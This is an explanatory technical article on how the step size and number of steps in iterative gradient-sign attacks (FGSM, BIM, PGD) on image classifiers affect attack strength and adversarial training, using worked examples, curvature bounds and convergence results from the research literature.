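# Step size in iterative l-infinity attacks: how far smaller steps help adversarial training

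## Gradient-sign attacks, their step size and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Attackers usually make one by following the gradient of the model's error, either in one large step or in many small ones. The standard defence, adversarial training, trains the model on such examples. Both the attack and the defence depend on the step size, which is how far a single step moves each pixel. Smaller steps let the attack correct its direction more often, but it then needs more of them to cover a given distance, and each step takes computing time. In *Using Intuition from Empirical Properties to Simplify Adversarial Training Defense*, Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2019) asked how much smaller steps help, and whether there is a point below which shrinking them further has almost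 no benefit.

### Loss, gradient and budget

An image classifier takes the pixel values x of a picture and returns a probability for each class, such as the ten handwritten digits in MNIST or the ten kinds of animal and vehicle in CIFAR-10. A loss function L(θ, x, y) is small when a network with weights θ gives the true label y a high probability, and large when it doesn't. Most papers use the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of that probability. Ordinary training computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and uses it to adjust the weights so that the loss falls. Backpropagation can just as easily compute the gradient with respect to the input, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. An attacker uses this gradient to change the pixels so that the loss rises, while keeping the weights fixed.

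An attacker with no restriction could replace the image with a different picture, so the attack is limited by a budget, ε. Under an l-infinity budget, each pixel can change independently by at most ε, so the permitted images fill a box around the original. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) motivates this bound by the precision of digital images. An 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so a classifier should not react to changes smaller than that. Some papers write pixel values from 0 to 255 and others from 0 to 1, so ε = 8 on the first scale is the same budget as ε = 8/255 on the second.

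Suppose that the loss were exactly linear inside the box:

$$L(x+\delta) = L(x) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i, \qquad |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon,$$

where g_i is the gradient for pixel i. Each pixel has its own allowance, so the terms of the sum don't compete. The best choice is to push every pixel the full ε in the direction of its gradient's sign, which raises the loss by ε∑|g_i|, and no other permitted change does better. Take three pixels with gradients 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02 and a budget of 8. The sign step moves them by 8, −8 and 8 and gains 4.96. A step along the gradient itself, scaled until the first pixel hits the budget, moves them by 8, −1.6 and 0.32 and gains only 4.17, because it leaves most of the allowance of the second and third pixels unused. In a real image there are thousands of such pixels. As Goodfellow and colleagues pointed out, the total gain grows in proportion to their number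 while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε, so many invisible changes can add up to a large one.

For logistic regression, where the classifier's score is linear in the input, the sign step is exactly the worst permitted perturbation. With ε = 0.25 on the 0-to-1 scale, it raised the error of a model that tells 3s from 7s from 1.6% to 99%. The same ε made a maxout network, a deep model with piecewise-linear units, misclassify 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST images. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) presented this as evidence that deep networks are themselves close to linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested that assumption directly by finding the linear pieces of a network's output along a line in input space. An image and its sign-step counterpart lay on different pieces, and there was significantly more non-linearity along the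 attack direction than along a random one. The argument for the sign step therefore holds at the point where the gradient was measured and weakens with distance from it, which is a reason to stop partway and measure the gradient again.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) of Goodfellow and colleagues doesn't stop partway. It spends the whole budget at once:

$$x^{adv} = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

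Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, turned this into the basic iterative method (BIM), which repeats the move with a smaller step size α and takes a fresh gradient each time:

$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\big\{x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\big\}.$$

The clipping function enforces the budget, pixel by pixel:

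$$\mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x'\} = \min\big\{255,\; x+\varepsilon,\; \max\{0,\; x-\varepsilon,\; x'\}\big\}.$$

The attack clips each pixel value to within ε of the original and to the valid brightness range of 0 to 255.

Most papers now use the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues made standard in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017). Under an l-infinity budget, its update is the same as BIM's, but PGD starts from a random point inside the box. The software library described in *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) therefore implements BIM as PGD with the random start switched off.

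Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100 and the budget is 8, so it may end anywhere from 92 to 108. If the first gradient is positive, FGSM moves the pixel to 108 in one step. The table follows the same pixel through seven steps of size 2, once under BIM and once under PGD with a random start at 95. For simplicity, both runs use the same sequence of gradient signs, although in a real attack the signs would depend on the path.

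| Step | Sign of the gradient | BIM, from 100 | PGD, from 95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | + | 102 | 97 |
| 2 | + | 104 | 99 |
| 3 | + | 106 | 101 |
| 4 | − | 104 | 99 |
| 5 | + | 106 | 101 |
| 6 | + | 108 | 103 |
| 7 | + | 108 (clipped from 110) | 105 |

The sign can flip at step 4 because all the other pixels have moved too, and at the new point a brighter pixel lowers the loss. FGSM computes the gradient only once, so it can't respond to this change. BIM recomputes the gradient at each step and responds to the flip, but it still reaches the edge because seven steps of 2 add up to more than the budget. If it had stopped after four steps, having moved a total distance of 8, the pixel would have finished at 104 with half its allowance unused. The PGD run never reaches the edge because it began 13 units away and the reversal reduced its progress by two steps.

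Mądry and colleagues mention that they chose sign steps because the step size is then simpler to set. Any pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly α, however steep or flat the loss is, so α is in the same units as ε and directly comparable to it.

### Adversarial training and what it costs

Goodfellow and colleagues already used their attack for training. They minimised an average of two losses, one on the clean image and one on its FGSM version, and recomputed the FGSM images continually so that they fitted the current weights. Mądry and colleagues restated the goal as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

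$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

The part in brackets is the inner maximisation, the search for the worst perturbation within the budget. In practice, the training loop takes a batch of images, runs N steps of PGD against the current network, and then updates the weights on the perturbed images.

Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, supports this weight update. If δ is a true maximiser, an update computed at δ also lowers the maximum. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because the loss of a typical network has kinks and PGD finds only local maxima. They report that the adversarial loss still falls steadily during training. But the theorem doesn't specify how good an approximate maximiser has to be, and step size partly determines how good it is.

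Each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, and the weight update needs one more. Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training for Free!*, therefore estimate that training with N attack steps takes roughly N + 1 times as much computation as ordinary training. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, use the same estimate for FGSM, where N = 1, and count one epoch (one pass through the training data) as two ordinary epochs. Measured times are a little lower than the formula predicts. On CIFAR-10, Shafahi and colleagues report 780 minutes for ordinary training and 5,418 for training with seven PGD steps, which is about 7 times as long rather than the predicted 8.

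In the 2019 paper by Liu and colleagues, a training epoch on one graphics card took 17.12 seconds with FGSM, 56.47 with ten BIM steps and 142.37 with thirty. Each additional step therefore took about 4.3 seconds, and everything else took about 13. At thirty steps, the attack accounted for around nine-tenths of the training time. If ten steps produced the same network, using them instead would cut training time by 60%.

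### Three settings, often tied together

Budget, step size and number of steps are separate choices. The budget defines which perturbations count. The other two describe how the attacker searches among them, and their product Nα, the total travel, is the distance a pixel would cover if every step went the same way and nothing were clipped. (The weight update has a step size of its own, the learning rate. *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes* (2026) calls α the "attack step size", which avoids the confusion.)

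The simplest rule is α = ε/N, which makes total travel equal the budget. Liu and colleagues used it in 2019, and *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* (2026) still uses it on financial images. Other rules allow more travel than the budget. Kurakin and colleagues moved pixels by 1 per step and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) steps, a heuristic meant to let the image reach the edge of the box with a manageable amount of computation. Current work often allows far more travel, as in the training setup of *Robust Alignment* (2026) and the test attack of *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026). The training attack in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* (2026), however, travels much less than its budget.

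| Work | Purpose | ε | α | N | Total travel ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget* | training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.33 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2019 | training and testing | 0.3 (MNIST) | ε/N | varied | 1 |
| *When Fusion Helps and When It Breaks* | testing | varied | ε/10 | 10 | 1 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | testing | 16 | 1 | 20 | 1.25 |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | training | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33 |
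| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | training | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75 |
| *Robust Alignment* | training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 10 | 2.5 |
| *Geometry Is Not Robustness* | testing | varied | ε/4 | 20 | 5 |

The first row uses the same budget and step size as the MNIST recipe of Mądry and colleagues, but a quarter of the steps. No input coordinate can move by more than 0.10, so the network trains against a much smaller box than the nominal 0.3. The paper discloses this and uses a different attack for its final tests, with a random start and ten steps of ε/5. Each coordinate can then move by up to 2ε, just enough to cross the box from one side to the other.

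*How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?* (2023) reports that some standard PGD step sizes were so small that they unintentionally left the perturbation well short of ε. It instead chose the step size as if the perturbation were a random walk, which moves away from its starting point much more slowly than steps in a constant direction, and then doubled the result.

The phrase "a smaller step size" is ambiguous unless we also know how the number of steps N changes. If N stays fixed while the step size α shrinks, the total distance the attack can move also shrinks, and it may weaken because it can't reach the perturbation limit ε. If N grows to compensate, that distance stays constant, but under the rule α = ε/N, any pixel that reverses direction even once ends short of the limit. If α stays fixed while N grows, the attack can move further, but its steps are no finer.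 Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, warn that the number of iterations alone is a misleading guide to an attack's strength, and list the fixed step size as a weakness of standard PGD.

Liu, Khalil and Khreishah (2020), in *Using Single-Step Adversarial Training to Defend Iterative Adversarial Examples*, introduced a notation that specifies the step size and the number of steps separately. BIM(n1, n2) takes n2 steps of size ε/n1, so the step sizes add up to ε in BIM(10, 10) and to 2ε in BIM(10, 20). They call a setting with n1 < n2 "over-perturbation". The name is a little misleading, because clipping still keeps the final change within ε even though the step sizes add up to more.

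### The question of 2019

Liu and colleagues started from the common view that smaller steps give the attacker a better picture of the network's decision boundary, and so a stronger example. They asked how much smaller steps help, and whether there is a step size "beyond which the improvement starts to vanish". They found such a limit at around five to ten steps on two small datasets, and reported that reducing the step size further helps adversarial training only marginally.

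"Limit" here means a threshold of usefulness. The calculus sense of the word leads to a different claim, that the path of the image approaches one definite curve as α goes to zero with total travel held fixed. Such convergence would not by itself give a step size at which the remaining error is small enough to ignore. The idea is natural, though, because *Adversarial flows* (2024) shows that FGSM is a single step, of size ε, of Euler's method for following a continuous flow, and BIM with small steps looks like the same method on a finer grid.

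An attack's strength saturates when, past some N, the measured loss or error rate it causes on a given network hardly changes. This can happen without convergence. When Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses clustered tightly, although the local maxima lay far apart. Two step sizes could likewise lead to different images that cause the same loss.

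For adversarial training, the practical question is whether smaller steps produce a more robust network. Most of the 2019 evidence came from attacking finished networks, though it included one comparison between a network trained on ten-step BIM and another trained on thirty-step BIM. Inferring the training benefit from attack strength is risky because a network adapts during training to the particular attack used. For example, a wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM examples classified 95.1% of FGSM images correctly but 0.0% of images from seven-step PGD. Wong and colleagues later called this kind of failure catastrophic overfitting, and it can't be predicted from an attack's strength against a finished network.

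## Why smaller steps follow the loss more closely, with diminishing returns

The 2019 question presupposes that smaller steps help at least somewhat. Liu and colleagues explain this by saying that a smaller step may give the attacker a "better observation of NN's decision hyperplane", meaning the boundary where the network's predicted class changes. That isn't quite right, because the BIM and PGD updates don't search for the boundary. Each step uses only the signs of the gradient at the current image, which are the same whatever the step size and carry no information about how far away the boundary is.

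Smaller steps shorten the distance over which the attacker relies on each gradient. FGSM uses a single gradient for the full distance ε. With ten steps of ε/10, the attacker uses each gradient for only a tenth of that distance, so the path follows the loss more closely. The 2019 phrase can be read more charitably as meaning that the later gradients come from points nearer the boundary, which FGSM never samples. But the attack increases the loss, and the loss can rise without the image crossing the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2018) point out in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* that a two-class network with the usual logarithmic loss is right exactly as long as the loss stays at or below log 2, about 0.69. If finer steps raise the loss on an image to 4 where coarser ones reached 3, the attacker has followed the loss more closely, but the network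 misclassifies the image in both cases.

With α = ε/N, a pixel whose gradient keeps the same sign through all N steps ends exactly ε from its original value, as it would under FGSM. BIM and FGSM can therefore differ only in pixels whose gradient changes sign during the attack. How much small steps help depends on how many signs flip and how early, which depends on how fast the gradient changes as the attack changes the image.

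### The least that one step can gain

Balles, Pedregosa and Le Roux (2020), in *The Geometry of Sign Gradient Descent*, argue that the natural way to measure this change for sign steps is

$$\|\nabla L(x') - \nabla L(x)\|_1 \le C\,\|x'-x\|_\infty .$$

The l-infinity distance on the right is the largest change in any one pixel. The l1 norm on the left adds up the absolute changes in the gradient over all pixels. The constant C measures curvature. If C is 0, the gradient is the same everywhere and the loss is linear.

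Suppose the attacker is at x, where the gradient is g, and moves every pixel by α in the direction of its sign, s. If the gradient stayed as it was, the loss would rise by α‖g‖₁. But after a fraction u of the step, every pixel has moved by uα, so the gradient may have changed by up to Cuα. The rate at which the loss rises over the step can then be lower than expected by up to Cuα². Integrating over u from 0 to 1 turns the u into a half:

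$$L(x+\alpha s) \;\ge\; L(x) + \alpha\,\|g\|_1 - \frac{C\alpha^2}{2}.$$

Balles and colleagues state the inequality for minimisation, with the signs reversed. *TUON* (2026), a paper about an optimiser for training language models, proves the inequality for any norm by the same integration along a line.

The gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α². Halving the step quarters the penalty of each step, and since the attack then needs twice as many steps, the total penalty halves. For N steps of size ε/N, the sum is

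$$L(x_N) \;\ge\; L(x_0) + \frac{\varepsilon}{N}\sum_{t=0}^{N-1}\|g_t\|_1 - \frac{C\varepsilon^2}{2N}.$$

Clipping to the budget has no effect, because no pixel can move further than ε in total. Two steps remove half of the one-step penalty, five remove 80%, ten remove 90% and thirty remove 96.7%. Going from ten steps to thirty triples the attack's computation and removes another 6.7% of the original penalty.

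This is a bound on a guarantee, so those percentages don't predict accuracy. The middle term also depends on N, because changing N changes the path and therefore the gradients along it. C is a worst case over all pairs of points, while an attack passes through only a few points. A change in the loss affects accuracy only when an image crosses the decision boundary.

C is also hard to compute for a real network, so it can't simply be used to choose N. For a twice-differentiable loss, Balles and colleagues show that C is the largest value that a certain norm of the Hessian (the matrix of second derivatives) takes anywhere, and that computing this norm is NP-hard. They also show that C depends on how strongly the inputs interact. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs. If every input's own second derivative were c and no two inputs interacted, C would be 3,072c. If every pair interacted with the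 same strength and sign, C would be 3,072 times larger, because changing any input would then shift the gradient for every other input.

ReLU units pass positive values on unchanged and turn negative ones into zero, so a ReLU network's scores are piecewise linear in its input. The gradient jumps where the linear pieces meet, so strictly no finite C exists. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues get around this by comparing gradients at points a set distance apart, which averages over the jumps in between. Measuring over a distance of about α seems right here too, since an attacker who takes steps of that size doesn't sample the gradient at finer intervals.

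### An example with two inputs

A toy example has two inputs, a and b, and the loss 2a + 0.7b − b². Both inputs start at 0, and the budget is 1. The gradient for a is always 2, so the best value of a is 1. The gradient for b is 0.7 − 2b, which is positive below 0.35 and negative above it, so the best value of b is 0.35. The highest loss within the budget is therefore 2.1225. The table shows what BIM finds with steps of 1/N.

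| N | Values of b after each step | Average l1 norm of the gradient | Penalty | Final loss | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.70 | 1.00 | 1.70 | 0.4225 |
| 2 | 0.5, 0 | 2.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.1225 |
| 4 | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.25 | 2.10 | 0.0225 |
| 10 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, then 0.3 and 0.4 in turn, ending at 0.4 | 2.22 | 0.10 | 2.12 | 0.0025 |
| 30 | up to 0.367 in steps of 0.033, then 0.333 and 0.367 in turn, ending at 0.333 | 2.156 | 0.033 | 2.1222 | 0.0003 |

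Only b's gradient changes, by 2 for each unit that b moves, so C is 2 and the penalty Cε²/(2N) is 1/N. Because the loss here is quadratic and b moves by the full α at every step, the inequality becomes an equality, and the final loss is the average gradient norm minus the penalty, up to rounding. Going from one step to ten lowers the penalty by 0.90 but raises the loss by only 0.42, because the average gradient norm also falls, from 2.70 to 2.22. It falls because b is near 0.35, where the slope in its direction is small, for more of the attack.

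The shortfall shrinks faster than the guarantee suggests. Once b has passed 0.35, it moves back and forth across that value and stays within one step of it. The shortfall is the square of that distance, so it stays below 1/N². But it doesn't shrink smoothly. With three steps, b goes to 0.333, 0.667 and back to 0.333, and the final loss is 2.1222, as good as with thirty steps and better than with four or ten. Three steps do this well only because a multiple of one third happens to lie close to 0.35. Such accidents should average out over thousands of pixels, but a small wobble in a measured curve needn't mean anything.

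Suppose the network misclassifies once the loss exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 1.5, one step is enough and smaller steps add nothing. At 2.05, the attack needs at least three steps, and at 2.13, no attack within the budget succeeds. The path is the same in all three cases, yet someone who measured only accuracy would reach three different conclusions about how much small steps help.

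FGSM fails in this example because a single sign step moves a and b equally far, when a should go to the edge and b about a third of the way. Several small steps can move them different distances. A shorter single step would do worse. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) derives the best length for a single sign step when the loss is quadratic. If the loss bends downwards along the step, the best length is the l1 norm of the gradient divided by the strength of that bend, up to the attacker's maximum. Here that gives 2.7/2 = 1.35, which is more than the budget, so the full step is already the best single step.

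b moves back and forth because the sign step discards the size of the gradient. At b = 0.3 the slope is 0.1, a seventh of what it was at the start, but b still moves by the full α. *The Power of Decaying Steps* (2026) rewrites the sign step for each coordinate as an ordinary gradient step with a rate of α divided by the size of the gradient. Near a local maximum the gradient approaches zero and this rate grows without bound, which causes fluctuations. To counter this, the paper makes each coordinate's rate shrink steadily.

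*Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) instead uses the behaviour of PGD's fixed step to save computation without weakening the attack. The example shows why this can work. If the ten-step attack continues at the same step size, a stays clipped at 1 and b alternates between 0.3 and 0.4, which happen to give the same loss, so further steps don't increase it. Only a smaller α could increase the loss, and by at most 0.0025.

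### When the loss is nearly linear

If C is 0, the penalty is 0 for any N, no sign flips, and BIM ends where FGSM does. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) measure how closely a real network meets this condition. They take the cosine of the angle between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point in the box around it. The cosine is 1 for a linear loss and about 0 when the two gradients are nearly orthogonal.

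They tracked this for a ResNet-18, a common image network, during FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255. For roughly the first 23 epochs, the average loss under PGD was at most 1.05 times the average loss under FGSM. Then the cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within one epoch, and FGSM no longer came close to the worst case. Small steps can therefore gain almost nothing at one point in training and a great deal at another, even with the same architecture, data and budget.

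Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, measure the departure from linearity in units of loss:

$$\gamma(\varepsilon, x) = \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \big|\,L(x+\delta) - L(x) - \delta^{\top}\nabla L(x)\,\big| .$$

The quantity γ is the largest error that a linear approximation of the loss, with gradient g, makes anywhere in the box. FGSM raises the loss by at least ε‖g‖₁ − γ, and no permitted perturbation raises it by more than ε‖g‖₁ + γ. So even a perfect attack can raise the loss by at most 2γ more than FGSM does, however small its steps.

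Qin and colleagues trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 with 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 PGD steps and recorded γ on the training images. With four or more steps, γ was around 0.1, so no attack could exceed FGSM's loss on a typical image by more than about 0.2. For comparison, a ten-class network that gives every class the same probability has a loss of 2.3. With one or two steps, γ was around 10, which gives a bound of about 20, too large to be useful. They estimated γ with a 50-step search that may miss the worst point, so the true values could be somewhat higher, but this is unlikely to explain a hundredfold difference.

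Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measured the curvature more directly. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 in the ordinary way, then for 20 more epochs on adversarial examples, and computed the eigenvalues of the Hessian with respect to the input, averaged over 100 test images. The extra training greatly reduced the curvature. They then attacked both versions of the network with a budget of 4 on the 0-to-255 scale.

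| Network | Accuracy under FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 38.0% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| After adversarial training | 61.0% | 57.2% | 56.9% |

Before the extra training, going from one attack step to twenty lowered the network's accuracy by 37.8 percentage points. Afterwards, it lowered accuracy by 4.1 points, which the paper attributes to the lower curvature. In both rows, going from seven steps to twenty makes a difference of only 0.3 points. The undefended network had almost no accuracy left to lose after seven steps. The defended network still had plenty, so only its result is evidence that finer steps have stopped finding better perturbations.

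In 2020, Liu and colleagues thought that saturation exists because the loss that PGD searches is "highly tractable". They cited Mądry and colleagues, whose many restarts ended at similar losses. This explanation seems weaker to me than curvature.

Runs that start from different points reach similar final losses, so the starting point hardly matters. Even so, the largest usable step size depends on how far an image can move before its gradient signs change.

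### More curvature and larger budgets

The penalty term gives a rough rule for where saturation should set in. Suppose the attacker doesn't mind a penalty of up to τ. Setting Cε²/(2N) equal to τ gives

$$N = \frac{C\varepsilon^2}{2\tau}, \qquad \alpha = \frac{\varepsilon}{N} = \frac{2\tau}{C\varepsilon}.$$

If the allowed error is fixed, doubling the curvature requires twice as many steps, each half as long, and doubling the budget requires four times as many, again half as long. But a larger budget also increases the possible gain, so it may be fairer to allow an error equal to a fixed share f of the linear gain ε‖g‖₁. The step size is then 2f‖g‖₁/C, which doesn't depend on the budget. By this standard, a rule such as "five steps are enough" can't hold for every budget, but a rule about step size might, provided that the gradient and the curvature stay the same.

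The saturation point on one dataset is a poor guide to the saturation point on another, even at the same budget. Teymourian and colleagues tracked the size of their best single step during training at 8/255. On CIFAR-10, it stayed at the permitted maximum except in a few early batches, which suggests a nearly linear loss. On PathMNIST, a set of medical images with finer textures, the loss's curvature repeatedly reduced it.

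Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that training with one, two or ten attack steps gave almost the same robustness on CIFAR-10 for budgets up to 6/255. Above that, one-step training eventually collapsed, and two-step training did too at larger budgets. This order would make sense if a bigger box contains more curvature for each step to cross.

Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, report a similar pattern on MNIST. Their method uses no attack steps. It determines a ReLU network's local linear behaviour from which units are active and trains against that. It matched forty-step PGD training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's l2 norm, and three-step training up to 2%. It fell behind for larger perturbations, which they attribute to perturbations leaving the linear region around the image. Because these percentages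 use the l2 norm, they don't translate into l-infinity values of ε, but the results do show that many steps become useful only once perturbations can leave the linear region.

*On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (Liu, Salzmann and colleagues, 2020; a different group from the 2019 paper's) shows that larger budgets produce sharper minima and more scattered gradients with respect to the network's weights. A tiny change in the weights can switch which perturbation is the worst one, and the weight gradient then jumps by an amount that can grow in proportion to ε. This makes training harder and matters when choosing the learning rate. But the finding gives no value for C, because the attack changes the pixels rather than the weights, and a network can have a sharp minimum in its weights while its loss is nearly linear in the image.

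## What mathematics proves about the attack as the step shrinks to zero

The curvature penalty shrinks as the steps get smaller, but that doesn't determine where the attacked image ends up. In *Adversarial flows*, Weigand, Roith and Burger prove that, if the loss is smooth, BIM's path approaches a continuous curve as the step size goes to zero, although different sequences of step sizes may lead to different curves. Their result is about a fixed network, so extending it to adversarial training requires further theory.

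### A curve that raises the loss as fast as possible

Euler's method approximates the path of a point whose velocity depends on its position. It computes the velocity at the current point, moves in a straight line for a short time, and repeats. BIM does this with the sign of the loss gradient as the velocity and the step size α as the time per step. No pixel moves faster than speed 1, so time here is the same as total travel, and after time t no pixel has moved further than t.

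The sign function jumps from −1 to 1 where a gradient crosses zero, and a differential equation with such a jump may have no solution. One example is the loss a − (b − a/2)², which has a ridge along b = a/2, with a and b both starting at 0. On the ridge the gradient for b is zero, so the sign rule gives b a velocity of 0. But a keeps moving at speed 1, so b immediately falls below a/2 and gets a velocity of 1. To stay on the ridge, b would need a velocity of 1/2, but the sign function returns only −1, 0 or 1.

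A differential inclusion gets around this by allowing a set of velocities at each point instead of a single one:

$$u'(t) \in \underset{\|v\|_\infty \le 1}{\arg\max}\; \langle v, \nabla L(u(t))\rangle .$$

A pixel's velocity must equal the sign of its gradient, unless the gradient is zero, in which case the velocity can be anything from −1 to 1. The path with a = t and b = t/2 therefore satisfies the inclusion. BIM, which treats the sign of zero as zero, moves b on every second step and stays within α/2 of that path.

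Weigand and his co-authors call a solution an ∞-curve of maximal slope. Until it reaches the edge of the budget, it satisfies

$$\|u'(t)\|_\infty \le 1, \qquad \frac{d}{dt}L(u(t)) = \|\nabla L(u(t))\|_1 ,$$

and no path with the same speed limit can raise the loss faster from the point it has reached. Over a total travel of ε, the loss rises by ε times the average l1 norm of the gradient along the curve. This is what remains of the bound for N steps once the penalty, which is proportional to 1/N, has gone.

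These curves don't slow down near a maximum. In a one-dimensional example from the paper, a point minimising x²/2 starts at x = 1, moves at full speed to 0 and stops there. An ordinary gradient flow would slow down as the slope fell and never reach 0.

### The convergence theorem and clipping

The theorem assumes an l-infinity budget and a loss whose gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that the gradient changes by at most a fixed multiple of the distance moved. Fix a total travel T and run BIM with step sizes T/1, T/2, T/3 and so on. Then there are a curve u of maximal slope and an infinite selection n₁ < n₂ < … of these runs such that

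$$\big\|x^{(n_i)}_{\lceil t n_i/T\rceil} - u(t)\big\| \to 0 \quad \text{for every } t \in [0,T],$$

where the superscript is the number of steps in the run and the subscript is the step reached at time t.

The proof uses compactness. All the runs start from the same image and have the same maximum speed, so they stay in a bounded region and can't oscillate arbitrarily fast. Some subsequence of them must therefore converge, and because the loss is smooth, the limit satisfies the inclusion. But this argument doesn't show how quickly the runs converge. A ten-step path could almost coincide with the curve, or a thousand-step path could still be far from it, without contradicting the theorem.

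Clipping never acts under the rule α = ε/N, but it can when the steps add up to more than ε. *Adversarial flows* shows that under an l-infinity budget, the clipped step is still the best allowed step for a linear loss. The points within one step of the current image form a box, and so do the points within the budget. Their overlap is also a box, so the best step moves each pixel as far as it can go in the direction of its gradient's sign. For example, if a pixel with a positive gradient is at 107, its upper limit is 108 and the step is 2, the best allowed value is 108. BIM reaches the same value by moving the pixel to 109 and clipping it to 108.

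The same argument covers clipping to the valid brightness range, which is also a box. It fails for a round budget, such as a limit on the l2 norm, because taking the best unrestricted step and projecting it back can give a worse point than searching the overlap directly.

### Different limits from the same start

The theorem selects a subsequence because more than one curve may satisfy the inclusion. The paper gives an example with two inputs in which the loss depends only on the first. The first input must move at full speed, but the second may move at any speed from zero to full speed because its gradient is always zero. The paths (t, 0) and (t, t) are both curves of maximal slope, and the loss rises equally along them.

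BIM itself wouldn't switch between these two paths, since it leaves a pixel with zero gradient where it is. A slightly more complicated loss does make it switch. Let the budget be 1, let a and b start at 0, and let the loss be

$$L(a,b) = 2a - (0.5-a)(b-0.35)^2 .$$

The gradient for a is always positive. While a is below 0.5, the gradient for b pushes b towards 0.35, and b soon starts to move back and forth across that value. Once a has passed 0.5, the gradient pushes b away from 0.35. The step size affects which side of 0.35 b is on when a passes 0.5, and that side determines where b goes for the rest of the attack.

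| Number of steps, each of size 1/N | Final b | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 2.211 |
| 12 | −0.083 | 2.094 |
| 14 | 0.786 | 2.095 |
| 102 | −0.147 | 2.124 |
| 108 | 0.843 | 2.121 |

As N increases, b keeps switching between end points near −0.15 and near 0.85, so the attacked image doesn't converge. (If N is a multiple of 20, b lands exactly on 0.35 and, in exact arithmetic, stays there.) The final loss is close to 2.125 at both end points, so an experimenter who measured only the loss at these four larger values of N would see the attack saturate.

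If only one curve of maximal slope started at the original image, the compactness argument would make the whole sequence converge to that curve. But pixels with a gradient of exactly zero aren't rare in practice. For instance, a dark border around a digit may not affect any active unit of a ReLU network.

### The numerical experiment

Weigand and his co-authors illustrate the theorem on a much smaller problem than image classification. They trained a ReLU network to separate 1,000 points in the plane that form two interlocking crescents. They then attacked one point near the decision boundary with a budget of 0.2 and step sizes of 0.2, 0.1, 0.02 and 0.001. The attack with step size 0.2 is FGSM, and the one with step size 0.001 takes 200 steps to cover the budget.

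No formula for the limiting curve is available, so they couldn't measure BIM's distance from it. Instead, they compared BIM with a second scheme that should approach the same kind of curve. At each step, the second scheme searches the whole box within reach for the highest loss, while BIM uses the gradient at the current point. For each step size, they ran both schemes from 50 starting points and averaged the largest distance between each pair of paths.

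This distance went to zero as the step size shrank, and at a faster rate for a network with GeLU units, a smooth alternative to ReLU. The result fits the theory, since the gap between the two schemes has to close if both approach the same curve. But it is weaker than a measurement of convergence, because the gap could also close without either scheme reaching the right curve. Agreement in two dimensions also doesn't establish what step size to use for a CIFAR-10 attack, which has 3,072 dimensions.

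The authors suggest that the slower rate for ReLU comes from the search scheme reaching points beyond a kink in the loss. Their example, written as a loss, is x₂ + max(x₁, 0.1), starting from (0, 0). The gradient for x₁ is zero until x₁ exceeds 0.1, so BIM moves only x₂. A search over a box wider than 0.1 finds the higher loss beyond the kink and moves both coordinates. After a total travel of 1, BIM reaches a loss of 1.1 and the search reaches 2, so the coarse search is a much better attack even though it approximates the limiting curve poorly.

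### What the limit leaves open

The limiting curve always takes the locally steepest route, which may lead to a poor end point. In the example with the switching b, the highest loss in the box is 2.911, at a = 1 and b = −1. Both limiting paths end far below that loss. Even FGSM reaches a higher loss than they do, because its single step jumps over the ridge where the small steps get stuck.

More travel doesn't necessarily help the attack. *On Neural Network approximation of ideal adversarial attack* (2023) studies a related projected gradient flow in the same kind of box and identifies where it stops. At a stopping point, each pixel either has a zero gradient or is at the edge of its allowed range with the gradient pushing it outwards. These conditions are local, so the flow can stop at a local maximum of the loss.

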